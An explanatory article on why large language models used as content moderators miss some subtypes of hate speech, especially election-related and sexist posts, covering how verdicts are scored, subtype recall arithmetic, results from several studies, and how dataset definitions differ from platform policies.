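# Why large language models used as content moderators miss some kinds of hate speech, including election-related and sexist posts

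## How does a language model moderate posts, and what does it mean to miss a kind of hate speech?

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and deciding what to do with posts that break them. On large platforms, software does much of the checking. For years that software was a classifier, a program that learns from thousands of posts labelled by hand (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026, in their survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*). A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can check posts without anyone labelling examples first. An operator gives it the post and a short instruction in plain English, such as "Is this post hateful?", and it returns an answer.

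An LLM used as a content moderator can get a decent overall score and still let through most posts of one kind, such as sexist posts or election-related hostility. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what the model does with a post and how researchers count its mistakes.

### From post to verdict

An LLM takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In moderation by prompt, a program pastes the post into a fixed instruction and passes the combined text to the model. The model generates a reply one token at a time, and the program interprets the reply as a yes-or-no verdict.

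It can be hard to get a clear verdict from a model's reply. In an early test, *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (2021), the model sometimes answered neither yes nor no. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) still describes a clean-up step so that "yes" and "Yes." count as the same answer. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) found two worse problems, especially with smaller models. Some replies refused to deal with hateful text at all, and others discussed the post sensibly but never gave an answer in the required form. The researchers therefore added the opening of an answer tag to the end of the model's reply, compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and took the likelier one as the verdict.

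That comparison can also produce a score. If p(Yes) and p(No) are the two probabilities, then

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

runs from 0 to 1, and the operator can choose a threshold, the score above which the moderator flags a post. Taking the likelier answer amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold catches more hateful posts and flags more harmless ones along with them. Scores also permit triage, in which the model ranks posts and people review the most suspect first. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested an interface that reads answer probabilities in this way from an unmodified LLM. Many studies take the bare answer instead. When Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, ran GPT-5.1 on a large sample of tweets, they got one discrete verdict per tweet, while the older classifiers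 they ran beside it gave scores. With a bare verdict there is no threshold to move, and the operator's main lever is the wording of the prompt.

To build a trained classifier, developers start with posts that annotators have already labelled. They attach a small extra layer, called a "classification head", to a language model, and training adjusts the model until the head's output matches the labels. Both methods can use an LLM, as some of Girón and colleagues' comparison classifiers did, but they differ in where the criterion for hate speech comes from. A trained classifier learns it from the annotators' decisions, including their quirks, while a prompted model relies on whatever its earlier training associated with the words "hate speech", plus anything the instruction adds.

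Training a model on labeled examples improves its performance on similar data. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters clearly beat the same base model given only a prompt. But the advantage can disappear on different data. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored at least 0.80 on held-out comments from the same collection but 0.27 on HateCheck, a set of test sentences written to probe hate-speech detectors. The two collections differ in their texts, annotators and definitions, so the drop can't be attributed to the definition alone. Still, a drop that large explains why operators might want a moderator whose criterion they can change by editing a sentence.

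### What the prompt contains

Prompting is zero-shot if the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot if it contains a handful. A generic instruction asks whether a post is hate speech without defining it or naming a kind, target or event. A definition prompt adds a written definition or policy. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models for Real-World Hate Speech Detection*, used one of each with GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT:

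| Part of the prompt | Generic instruction | Definition prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Do you think this comment is hate speech?" | The same |
| Definition | None | Hate speech attacks a person or group over an attribute such as sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, race, religion, or ethnic or national origin (paraphrased) |
| Post | The comment, in quotation marks | The same |
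| Permitted answers | "a. Yes" or "b. No" | The same |

Other teams' generic instructions differ only in phrasing. The one in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) reads "Is the following text hateful or not?" and forbids explanations. Paschalides and colleagues told their models to classify the text for hate speech and listed two outputs, "non-hate" and "hate". Their definition prompt added both a definition and a description of each output, so comparing their two prompts measures the combined effect of these additions.

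Sex appears in the definition that Guo and colleagues supplied, as one attribute among eight. Elections and politics appear in neither prompt.

### Hateful and merely offensive

Platform policies mostly define hate speech by its target. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits "direct attacks against people" based on a protected characteristic, and distinguishes people from concepts and institutions. The protected characteristics are sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, race, caste, ethnicity, national origin, religion, disability and serious illness. A protected group is one that a policy shields from attacks based on such a characteristic. Girón and colleagues compared the wording used by five platforms (Meta, YouTube, X, Reddit and TikTok) with that of five international and civil-society organisations, including the United Nations and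 UNESCO. The thresholds vary, but they found that all ten share two core elements, a protected target and hostile content.

A post can be vile without being hate speech if it has no protected target. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators sort tweets into three classes based on Twitter's 2022 policy. Hateful tweets attack a protected group or incite violence against it. Offensive tweets are abusive, profane or insulting but have no such target, so the policy permitted them. Everything else is neutral. A survey in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) taught its participants the distinction with two examples. The hateful one calls all members of a religious group terrorists and demands their deportation. The offensive one is "Stop acting like a bitch and grow up already." A reader could reasonably hesitate over the second example, because the insult has a gendered history but is aimed at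 one person. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate, even though it was the best of the models without task-specific training at telling hateful, offensive and normal posts apart.

The definition also covers only some political hostility, because political affiliation is not on Meta's list. A post that compares a party's voters to cockroaches falls outside the definition, but the same comparison aimed at immigrants falls inside it, since Meta protects immigrants from the most severe attacks. Research datasets may define hate speech differently, and *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) found no reported definition in 23 of the 135 it examined.

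### Subtypes, and two senses of "minority"

A subtype is a kind of hate speech defined by its target, its form or the event it responds to. Sexist hate speech is defined by its target. Implicit hate speech is defined by its form, since it uses stereotypes, irony or coded references rather than slurs or open hostility. In event-specific hate speech, the targets, terms or meaning depend on a particular event, such as an election. Such posts often depend on background context, which is the set of unstated facts about people, events or terms that a reader needs to understand the post. One post can belong to several subtypes. For example, a sneer at a female candidate that only makes sense to someone who followed the campaign is sexist, implicit and event-specific.

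"Minority hate speech" can mean hate against a minority group or a subtype of hate that is rare in the data, and hate speech can easily fit one meaning without the other. Black Americans are a minority group, yet race, ethnicity and national origin together make up the most common target category in the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled. Disabled people are a minority group, and abuse of them is also rare in the data; *HateDay* (2024), an earlier publication from the same annotation project, groups disability under "Other" with caste, age, occupation and social class. Sexist hate can be a minority kind only in the sense of being rare, because women are not a numerical minority.

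How rare gender-based hate is in a dataset depends partly on who collected the posts and how. *ParsHate* (2026) contains 10,000 Persian tweets, 31% of them hateful. Of the hateful tweets, 76.45% target politics and 1.94%, or about 60 tweets, target gender. In *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025), gender accounts for 21 target labels, or 0.30%. But Tonneau and colleagues, whose samples represent a full day of Twitter in eight languages, found that gender was the second most common target category. In CallMeSexist, one of the datasets that Guo and colleagues used, all the hateful posts are sexist because its makers set out to collect sexism.

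When a kind of hate speech is rare in a test set, a model's failures on it are hard to see. With only 21 sexist posts, each one shifts the measured success rate by almost five percentage points, so the estimate is imprecise. Sexist posts also barely affect the overall score. Rarity in the test set cannot by itself make a zero-shot model miss these posts, because the model did not learn from that set, but rarity in the text it did learn from might.

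### Counting the misses

A moderator that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | The post is hateful | The post is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The moderator flags it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **The moderator does not flag it** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

"Harmless" here means only "not hateful under the definition in use", so offensive posts with no protected target belong in the right-hand column. The standard measures are ratios of these four counts:

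- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of hateful posts that the moderator flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the moderator flags: FP / (FP + TN). It equals one minus specificity.

Recall uses only hateful posts, and the false-positive rate uses only harmless ones. Precision uses flagged posts of both kinds, so it also depends on the base rate (the share of all posts that are hateful) and drops when hateful posts are rare.

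Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the least informative figure for this purpose. USElectionHate, a set of tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, has 59 hateful posts among the 600 that Guo and colleagues used. A moderator that never flagged anything would be right about the other 541, so it would have 90% accuracy but zero recall. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or macro-F1, which is the average of the separate F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes, weighted equally. In one dataset from the study by Paschalides and colleagues, 782 of 3,203 comments are hateful, and a moderator that called every comment harmless would have 76% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

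No such correction protects a subtype. Macro-F1 balances hateful against harmless, and within the hateful class it still pools every kind of hate. Suppose each hateful post belongs to exactly one subtype (a post that is both sexist and election-related has to go somewhere, or get a category of its own). Then overall recall is the average of the subtype recalls, each weighted by that subtype's share of the hateful posts:

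overall recall = (share₁ × recall₁) + (share₂ × recall₂) + …

A moderator can have decent overall recall and still miss most hate speech of a particular kind. Suppose it reviews 1,000 hateful posts, of which 900 are of common kinds and 100 are election-related or sexist. If its recall is 0.90 on the common kinds and 0.40 on the rest, it flags 810 of the first group and 40 of the second, for an overall recall of 0.85. It misses 60 of the 100 election-related and sexist posts. Posts of these kinds therefore account for 40% of its 150 misses, although they are only 10% of the hateful posts.

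Even if the moderator caught none of the 100 posts, its overall recall would drop only slightly, to 0.81. Overall recall can also change when the moderator's ability does not. If an election campaign raised these posts' share of hateful posts from a tenth to a half, overall recall would fall to 0.65, even with the same model, prompt and recall on each kind. Missing a kind of hate speech therefore means having markedly lower recall on that subtype than on other hateful posts, which only a separate count for the subtype can reveal.

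A yes-or-no moderator has a recall for each subtype of hate speech but no natural precision for any of them. Each false negative is a hateful post and therefore has a subtype, but a false positive is a harmless post and has none. The moderator's "yes" also doesn't indicate which kind of hate it supposedly found.

Researchers can sort harmless posts by topic and measure how often a model wrongly flags posts on each one. HateCheck's labels record which group a sentence mentions even if the sentence does not attack that group, so researchers can calculate a false-positive rate for harmless sentences about women. Guo and colleagues could report a precision for CallMeSexist because they tested it as a separate dataset, with 429 sexist posts and 571 others. But that precision depends on which non-sexist posts they drew and how many, and it would be lower on a platform where sexist posts make up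 a much smaller share of the feed.

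## How much do models miss, and which kinds of hate do they miss most?

The starkest figures come from Guo and colleagues' 2023 test of GPT-3.5-turbo. With a generic instruction, the model caught 95% of the hateful posts in a general collection, but only 31% of the sexist posts in a second collection and 24% of the hateful posts in a third, about the 2020 US election. Many later models still do worse on hate against women, though how much worse varies a lot by model. But several recent models flag far too many posts when given a short prompt, so low recall can't be a general property of language models.

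### The 2023 figures

Guo and colleagues took posts from five existing datasets. HateXplain, collected from Twitter and the social network Gab, gave them 1,000 normal posts and 1,000 hateful ones, 200 each from the categories race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and miscellaneous. They left out the posts that HateXplain's annotators had called merely offensive. COVID-HATE contains anti-Asian tweets from the pandemic. CallMeSexist and USElectionHate are the English sexism and election sets, and SWSR is a set of Chinese comments from Sina Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter. With the generic instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo got these results:

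| Dataset | Hateful / harmless posts | Precision | Recall | Share of harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.95 | about 37% |
| COVID-HATE | 500 / 500 | 0.78 | 0.77 | about 22% |
| CallMeSexist | 429 / 571 | 0.81 | 0.31 | about 5% |
| USElectionHate | 59 / 541 | 0.54 | 0.24 | about 2% |
| SWSR (Chinese) | 500 / 500 | 0.73 | 0.36 | about 13% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. The model caught about 133 of the 429 sexist tweets and 14 of the 59 hateful election tweets. Recall was higher, at 0.72, when the four English sets were pooled, and accuracy was 0.77. Guo and colleagues judged the model generally adequate for detecting hate speech online.

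The election recall is based on only 59 posts, of which 14 were caught, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 36%. The published numbers also contain small inconsistencies. On CallMeSexist, for example, the precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 0.67, but the reported accuracy is 0.62. Both problems are far too small to explain the gap of more than 60 percentage points between these sets and HateXplain.

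GPT-3.5-turbo wrongly flagged more than a third of the normal posts in HateXplain, so it did not under-flag on every dataset. When asked the same question about harmless election tweets, it flagged only one in fifty.

HateXplain also includes hate about gender, and the model did much better on it than on the sexist posts in CallMeSexist. It missed about 50 of HateXplain's 1,000 hateful posts. Even if all 50 had been among the 200 posts about gender, its recall on those would still have been about 75%, more than twice its recall on CallMeSexist. So the topic alone can't explain the low recall on CallMeSexist, and the particular tweets in that dataset, or the way people labelled them, must matter too.

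Guo and colleagues also wrote three longer prompts: the definition prompt, a few-shot prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. The few-shot prompt gave the model ten random examples from HateXplain, half of them hateful, with their answers. The chain-of-thought prompt, meant to make the model reason before answering, used the same ten examples and added a short explanation of each answer. They ran the longer prompts only on HateXplain and the Chinese sexism set, so the study doesn't show how those prompts would have done on the English election and sexism sets.

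| Prompt | HateXplain: precision | HateXplain: recall | SWSR: precision | SWSR: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Definition | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Few-shot | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

On HateXplain, the chain-of-thought prompt reduced false alarms without lowering recall. On the Chinese set, it had the worst recall of the four prompts, and the model missed about four in five sexist comments. The definition didn't help on either set, even though it mentions sex.

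Guo and colleagues suggest that a generic prompt may not capture enough contextual knowledge about specific types of hate speech. For the Chinese set, they suggest that the chain-of-thought prompt missed linguistic and cultural factors, or that reasoning steps written in English led the model to make mistakes. They didn't test any of these explanations. Labelling may also be a cause, because the people who built the two English sets were looking for sexism and for political hostility, while Guo and colleagues asked the model about hate speech.

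Election posts also caused trouble for a model that was trained to detect hate speech rather than prompted to. Guo and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo with an existing hate speech detector based on RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model. The detector caught 60% of the sexist tweets but only 17% of the hateful election tweets.

### Recall by target in later models

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on posts from Bluesky, another platform similar to Twitter. Four were proprietary (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) and three were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers collected English posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled rude, intolerant or threatening, along with random unlabelled posts. Two of the researchers then judged posts again by Bluesky's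 criteria. Each prompt included Bluesky's one-line description of the label being tested. For intolerance, the label closest to hate speech, the description is "Discrimination against protected groups."

On posts where all the human verdicts agreed, sensitivity for rudeness was 95–98% and specificity was 91–96%. For intolerance and for threats, specificity was 98–100%, but sensitivity was substantially lower in every model except GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Across the three labels, sensitivity went as low as 72% among the proprietary models and 81% among the open-weight ones. No model fell below 95% on rudeness, so those lows must belong to intolerance or threats. (Chou and colleagues state the pattern the other way round in their abstract. The figures here are from their results section.)

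These models almost never miss rudeness, but most of them miss discrimination and threats noticeably more often. The gap is much smaller than the one from 2023, but the test was also easier. Chou and colleagues measured sensitivity only on posts that all the human judges agreed about, which leaves out the borderline cases. They also counted a post as flagged whenever the provider's content filter blocked it, which happened with 324 posts in GPT-4o's threat test and 130 in GPT-5's intolerance test, so some of the measured sensitivity comes from the filters. Because the intolerance label covers every protected group, the results include no separate figure for sexist posts.

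Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, do separate the targets. They ran eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on posts about ten groups, with a test set balanced between hateful and harmless posts. Besides recall, they report AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and moving the threshold doesn't change it. For six of the groups, the results were as follows (the average recall is calculated from the figures for each model):

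| Target of the posts | Average recall | Lowest and highest recall | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.79 | 0.52–0.96 | 0.69 |
| Latinx people | 0.65 | 0.32–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Black people | 0.62 | 0.30–0.80 | 0.58 |
| Christians | 0.54 | 0.29–0.72 | 0.67 |
| Women | 0.54 | 0.31–0.66 | 0.57 |
| Muslims | 0.53 | 0.24–0.69 | 0.59 |

The choice of model matters at least as much as the group being targeted. The largest Gemma model caught 96% of the hate against LGBTQ+ people and 59% of the hate against women. The smallest Qwen model caught 52% and 31%, respectively.

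Models missed hate against Christians about as often as hate against women, but their AUC was higher for Christians. This means they were better at ranking hateful posts about Christians above harmless ones, so a lower threshold would recover many of the misses with a tolerable number of false alarms. The models could barely tell hateful posts about women from harmless ones (AUC 0.57), so a lower threshold there would mostly add false alarms. Women had the lowest average AUC of the ten groups, but Black people, Muslims and white people were all within 0.02. These eight models are small by current standards, and their best AUC for any group was only 0.77.

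Much stronger models can still miss hate about women more often than hate about other groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models in September 2026, and two of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Recall can be far lower on unusual text. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), an LLM used to find sexism in parliamentary speeches had a recall of only 0.43–0.46. Long speeches in archaic language are probably harder to classify than tweets, and people also find it difficult to agree about sexism in them.

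### Scores and boundaries that shift with the group

Real posts about different groups also differ in wording, so a difference in recall may be due to the wording. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) avoided this problem by using generated sentences. A program combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of about 55 hateful phrases, and usually added a call to exclude or harm the group. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, 7,668 for each group. Neutral and positive sentences brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

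Fasching and Lelkes ran the sentences through seven systems: four prompted LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and three dedicated moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. They left a definition of hate speech out of the prompts to see what each model would classify as hate speech without one.

Each system scored every sentence from 0 to 1. Averaged over the systems, the scores were highest for hate about sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77), and much lower for hate about ideology (0.56) and interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.50). So on these blunt, explicit sentences, the systems were weak on political hostility, at least by this measure, but not on gender. They also disagreed widely about some political groups. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.42 on OpenAI's.

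A low score for ideology may be correct, since platform policies mostly don't protect political groups. But it means that abuse of one political camp during an election gets a lower score than the same abuse of an ethnic group. Average scores also don't measure recall, because a system that gives a set of sentences an average score of 0.56 might flag nearly all of them or very few, depending on its threshold.

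To find the thresholds, Fasching and Lelkes used the yes-or-no verdicts they had collected from the four LLMs along with the scores. For each model and group, they fitted a logistic regression, a curve that gives the probability of a "yes" at each score, and took the score where the verdict flips as the model's decision boundary. If a model applied one standard to everyone, the boundary would be the same for every group.

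None of the four models flagged sentences at the same score for every group. Mistral Large's boundary was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians or "woke people", around 0.5 for Asians, and above 0.6 for sentences containing slurs for Black people, though it often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its figures for them are less reliable. For the most severe slurs, the boundaries of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were effectively zero, so those models flagged nearly every such sentence whatever score they gave it. The services from OpenAI and Mistral had fixed boundaries, at about 0.40 and 0.63, but their scores for otherwise identical sentences still depended on the group.

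An operator who plans to fix low recall by moving a threshold would have to check recall separately for each group. With a prompted LLM, a score of 0.5 can go with a "yes" for one group and a "no" for another, so a single threshold on the score won't reproduce the model's yes-or-no answers. A moderation service applies the same threshold to every group, but its scores differ between groups.

The systems also differed in how they scored positive sentences that contained slurs. When the slurs were for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the sentences scores of 0.86 to 1.00 and would remove nearly all of them. OpenAI's service gave them scores of 0.02 to 0.14 and would leave nearly all of them up.

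All of these sentences came from templates, so the comparison between groups is well controlled. But the templated sentences contain no irony, coded language or references to events, so the results provide little evidence about how often models miss implicit or event-specific hate.

### Models that flag too much

Models given a short prompt can also flag too many posts instead of too few. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, asked six LLMs whether German social media posts were punishable under section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred. The prompt named the law but didn't explain it. On 868 posts, the models caught 89% to 100% of the punishable ones (recall), but only 28% to 37% of the posts they flagged were punishable (precision).

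Other recent tests had similar results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested how well LLMs find toxic posts in online discussion of AI. GPT-5-mini found 98% of them, but half of the posts it flagged were not toxic. Tonneau and colleagues found that on a full day of Twitter posts, GPT-5.1 reached high recall only at very low precision.

The same thing happens with sexism. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label them. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments as sexist, including religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles. Giving it the annotators' own definition of sexism reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained smaller models on labelled comments, and these made the opposite mistake of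 missing implicit sexism, such as statements about how women ought to behave. The two approaches had fairly close macro-F1 scores, so those scores alone don't show how different their mistakes were.

Political hate isn't always the difficult kind either. *ParsHate*, which studies Persian tweets where most of the hate is political, also tested how well models identify the target of a hateful tweet. LLaMA-3 had an F1 of 0.89 for politics and close to zero for rare targets such as ethnicity and occupation. GPT-5 found far more of the rare targets, often with a recall above 0.60, but with many false alarms. Identifying a target is a different task from flagging a post, and a model that favours the most common answer will do well on politics in this dataset. Still, LLaMA-3's result is evidence against the idea that language models miss political hate in general.

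### What decides which way a model errs

How much hate a moderator misses depends partly on the model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested two models from the same company on the same posts. GPT-5-mini had the highest recall of all the LLMs tested, but the newer GPT-5.4-mini agreed best with the human labels and beat GPT-5-mini on every measure except recall. Upgrading to a newer version can therefore change how much a moderator misses, even if the prompt stays the same.

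The procedure around the model can matter even more. Von Cossel also tried a rule tree, which splits the law into separate questions, including whether the post incites hatred, whether it targets a protected group, and whether it could disturb the public peace. The LLM answers each question with yes or no, and ordinary software combines the answers. Several conditions must all hold, so a single wrong "no" on any of them clears the post.

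Switching to the rule tree, with nothing else changed, cut GPT-5 mini's recall from 0.97 to 0.14, so it missed about six out of seven punishable posts. Mistral Large kept a recall of 0.89 with the same tree, and its precision rose from 0.35 to 0.86. The combination of GPT-5 mini and the rule tree therefore caused the misses.

How much a model misses can also depend on the form of its answer. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two systems that read written instructions as an LLM does but return a choice or a probability instead of text. On one dataset, the systems had to tell offensive posts from normal ones. When Laya had to choose between the two labels, it missed most of the offensive posts, and its F1 was 0.11. Its F1 on the same posts was 0.57 when it had to give the probability that each post was offensive.

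The wording of a prompt affects results even when the prompt names the kind of hate. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) gave eight OpenAI models a one-line instruction to classify whether a post is sexist. F1 scores varied much more across models, languages and set-ups than with a checklist of criteria (a standard deviation of 0.080 versus 0.031). One model's result with a short prompt is therefore a poor guide to how another model will perform with the same prompt.

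Finally, results vary with the dataset. Laya, which missed most of the offensive posts when it had to choose a label, flagged every violating sentence in HateModerate, a dataset built around Facebook's hate-speech policy. It also flagged nearly all the harmless ones, and its accuracy was 59%. Jev's recall on the same set was 98%, with an accuracy of 71%. The set-up may have contributed, because the systems had to choose between 41 rules that a sentence might break and a single option for "no rules broken".

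Much of this plausibly happens because a model with a short prompt falls back on a default idea of what deserves flagging. It then misses posts if a dataset's labels cover more than that idea, and raises false alarms if they cover less. Von Cossel explains the German results similarly, arguing that the models treated offensive posts as illegal even though criminal law is much narrower than ordinary notions of toxicity. The low recall on CallMeSexist and USElectionHate could be the reverse, with their labels covering more than GPT-3.5-turbo associated with "hate speech".

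The Arabic comments fit this account less well. Bazaid and Zubiaga's definition of sexism was broad and included the reinforcement of stereotypes, but GPT-5.6 Terra still flagged more comments than the annotators did. This may be because Bazaid and Zubiaga asked it about sexism directly, while Guo and colleagues asked only about hate speech. The studies also differ in model, language and platform, so their results can't show whether the prompts explain the difference.

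### Which models the evidence covers

For sexism, two studies tested models that were in use in the second half of 2026. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested GPT-5.6 Terra on Arabic comments and found that it flagged too many. Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on English test sentences and found extra misses for women in two of the four. Together, the studies don't show whether recent models tend to flag too much or too little.

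The closest evidence for GPT-6 comes from Paschalides and colleagues, who found that GPT-6 Sol often labels posts as hate when they are only offensive. This suggests that the model over-flags, but it doesn't show which kinds of hate it misses.

The evidence on elections is much older. The 24% recall on election hate is GPT-3.5-turbo's result on 59 tweets. Neither Chou and colleagues nor Debevc and colleagues had a separate set of election posts, and Fasching and Lelkes's sentences about ideological groups don't refer to any event.

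## Are the misses errors, or disagreements about what counts as hate?

Recall compares a model's decisions with human labels. If the annotators used a broader definition of hate speech than the model did, some of the posts it "missed" were not hate speech by its own definition. This probably explains much of GPT-3.5-turbo's low recall on election-related and sexist posts, because the labels in both datasets cover many posts that platforms' hate speech rules allow. The difference in definitions is unlikely to explain all of the misses.

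### What the election labels cover

Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, built the dataset that Guo and colleagues call USElectionHate. They collected 382,210 tweets from six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election to one week after it, then labelled a sample of 3,000. Their search terms included the candidates' names, campaign hashtags and insulting nicknames such as "Sleepy Joe" and "Phony Kamala". Searching for insults brings in more insulting tweets, and "sleepy" was among the ten words most typical of the tweets labelled hateful.

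A single label covers both hateful and offensive tweets, and it doesn't record whether the target was a group or one person. The annotation guidelines also included name-calling and belittling of political opponents, so "Dementia Joe" and "DonTheCon" both count as hateful. Under these rules, 352 of the 3,000 tweets (11.7%) are hateful.

The annotators did not agree on this at first. Two of them labelled three batches of 100 tweets and discussed their differences after each batch. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), rose from −0.02 on the first batch to 0.42 on the second and 0.73 on the third. One of them then labelled another 100 tweets alongside a new annotator, reaching a kappa of 0.62, and went on to label the full dataset alone.

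In the first batch, the same two annotators already agreed well about whether each tweet was for or against Trump (0.83) and Biden (0.81). So they mostly understood the tweets the same way but still disagreed about which were hateful. Their agreement about hate improved once the guidelines stressed name-calling. A model given a generic instruction is in roughly the same position as those annotators before their first discussion.

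### What the sexism labels cover

*Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of sexism from social psychology. Psychologists measure sexist attitudes by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "Men are better leaders than women." From seven of these questionnaires, the researchers derived four kinds of sexist content: expectations about how women and men should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, endorsements of inequality, and denial of inequality or rejection of feminism. Questionnaires measure opinions and would miss an insult that expresses none, so the researchers added a separate label for sexist phrasing. A tweet counts as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is sexist.

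The researchers found 3,826 tweets from 2008 to 2019 by searching for the phrase "call me sexist, but". They deleted the phrase before labelling, because a pilot showed that it made annotators more likely to judge the rest of the tweet sexist. Five crowdworkers, who had to pass a test on the definition, labelled each tweet, and it counted as sexist if at least three of them said it was. Agreement (kappa) was 0.62 for content and 0.82 for phrasing. Of the 1,280 tweets labelled, 773 (60%) were sexist. Most of the tweets were civil in tone, so their labels depend on the opinion expressed.

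The crowdworkers also relabelled samples from two older collections of tweets that earlier researchers had labelled sexist. Of these 1,356 tweets, 895 were not sexist by the new definition. Some were just rude, such as abuse of a woman who appeared on television. A moderator that agreed perfectly with the new labels would have a recall of 34% against the old ones, close to GPT-3.5-turbo's 31% on CallMeSexist.

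### What a platform's policy would cover

Researchers who reuse these datasets often treat both labels as "hate speech". Antypas and Camacho-Collados did so when they merged 13 datasets for *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023), counting all sexism as hate. They kept only the tweets aimed at groups from one collection of offensive tweets, reasoning that these were likely to attack protected characteristics. But they left the election labels unchanged, including hate labels on insults to individual candidates. Their test portion of the election data has 59 hateful tweets and 541 others, the same numbers that Guo and colleagues used.

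The table below applies Meta's current hateful conduct policy to examples that the two teams published. Other Meta policies, such as its violence and incitement policy, may cover some of these posts.

| Example | Dataset's label | Under the hateful conduct policy |
|---|---|---|
| "DonTheCon" | Hateful | Not covered: insults one politician's honesty |
| Democrats are "literally the nazis" | Hateful | Not covered: targets a political party |
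| "Dementia Joe" | Hateful | Arguable: the policy bans mocking people for a disease |
| Feminism is a "poison of victimhood" | Sexist | Not covered: attacks an idea |
| Women cannot drive | Sexist | Probably not covered: a stereotype, but not a dehumanising one |
| Girls shouldn't be allowed to commentate on football | Sexist | Covered: calls for excluding women from a job |
| "Burn all women!" | Sexist | Covered: calls for harm to a protected group |

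The share of hateful tweets that the policy would leave out can't be calculated from the election labels, because the annotators did not record who the target was. The share is probably large, since the guidelines were written to include insults to political opponents. Among the sexist tweets, the most common kind of content was stereotypes and comparisons, which the policy covers only in part. For example, it bans unsupported claims that one sex is inherently less intelligent, but not every claim that women are worse at something.

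Platform policies also change. An earlier version of Meta's policy banned statements of superiority and gave "I believe that males are superior to females" as an example. The current version drops that line. It also allows people to argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, so the football example would be allowed if it were about teachers. If researchers tested a moderator that follows the current policy against the sexism labels, they would count such posts as misses.

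Elections matter to the policy in one respect. Meta may remove attacks on ideas or institutions linked to a protected characteristic if they are likely to contribute to imminent harm, and it considers heightened tension, "such as an election", one sign of that risk. The attack must still involve a protected characteristic.

### How much disagreement lowers recall

Even people who share a definition don't flag all the same posts. Bazaid and Zubiaga kept all three annotators' votes on each comment in their study of Arabic sexism labels, published in November 2026. All three annotators agreed on 66% of the comments, but one disagreed on about 43% of those the majority labeled "sexist". Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because every annotator was right on at least 95% of the clear-cut test items hidden among the comments.

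If one of the three annotators, picked at random for each comment, had acted as the moderator, these votes imply an expected recall of about 86% against the majority label. GPT-5.6 Terra's recall was 88–89% when its prompt included the annotators' definition. So the model missed no more sexist comments than a typical annotator would have, but its precision was much lower (68–71%, against about 87% for the annotator).

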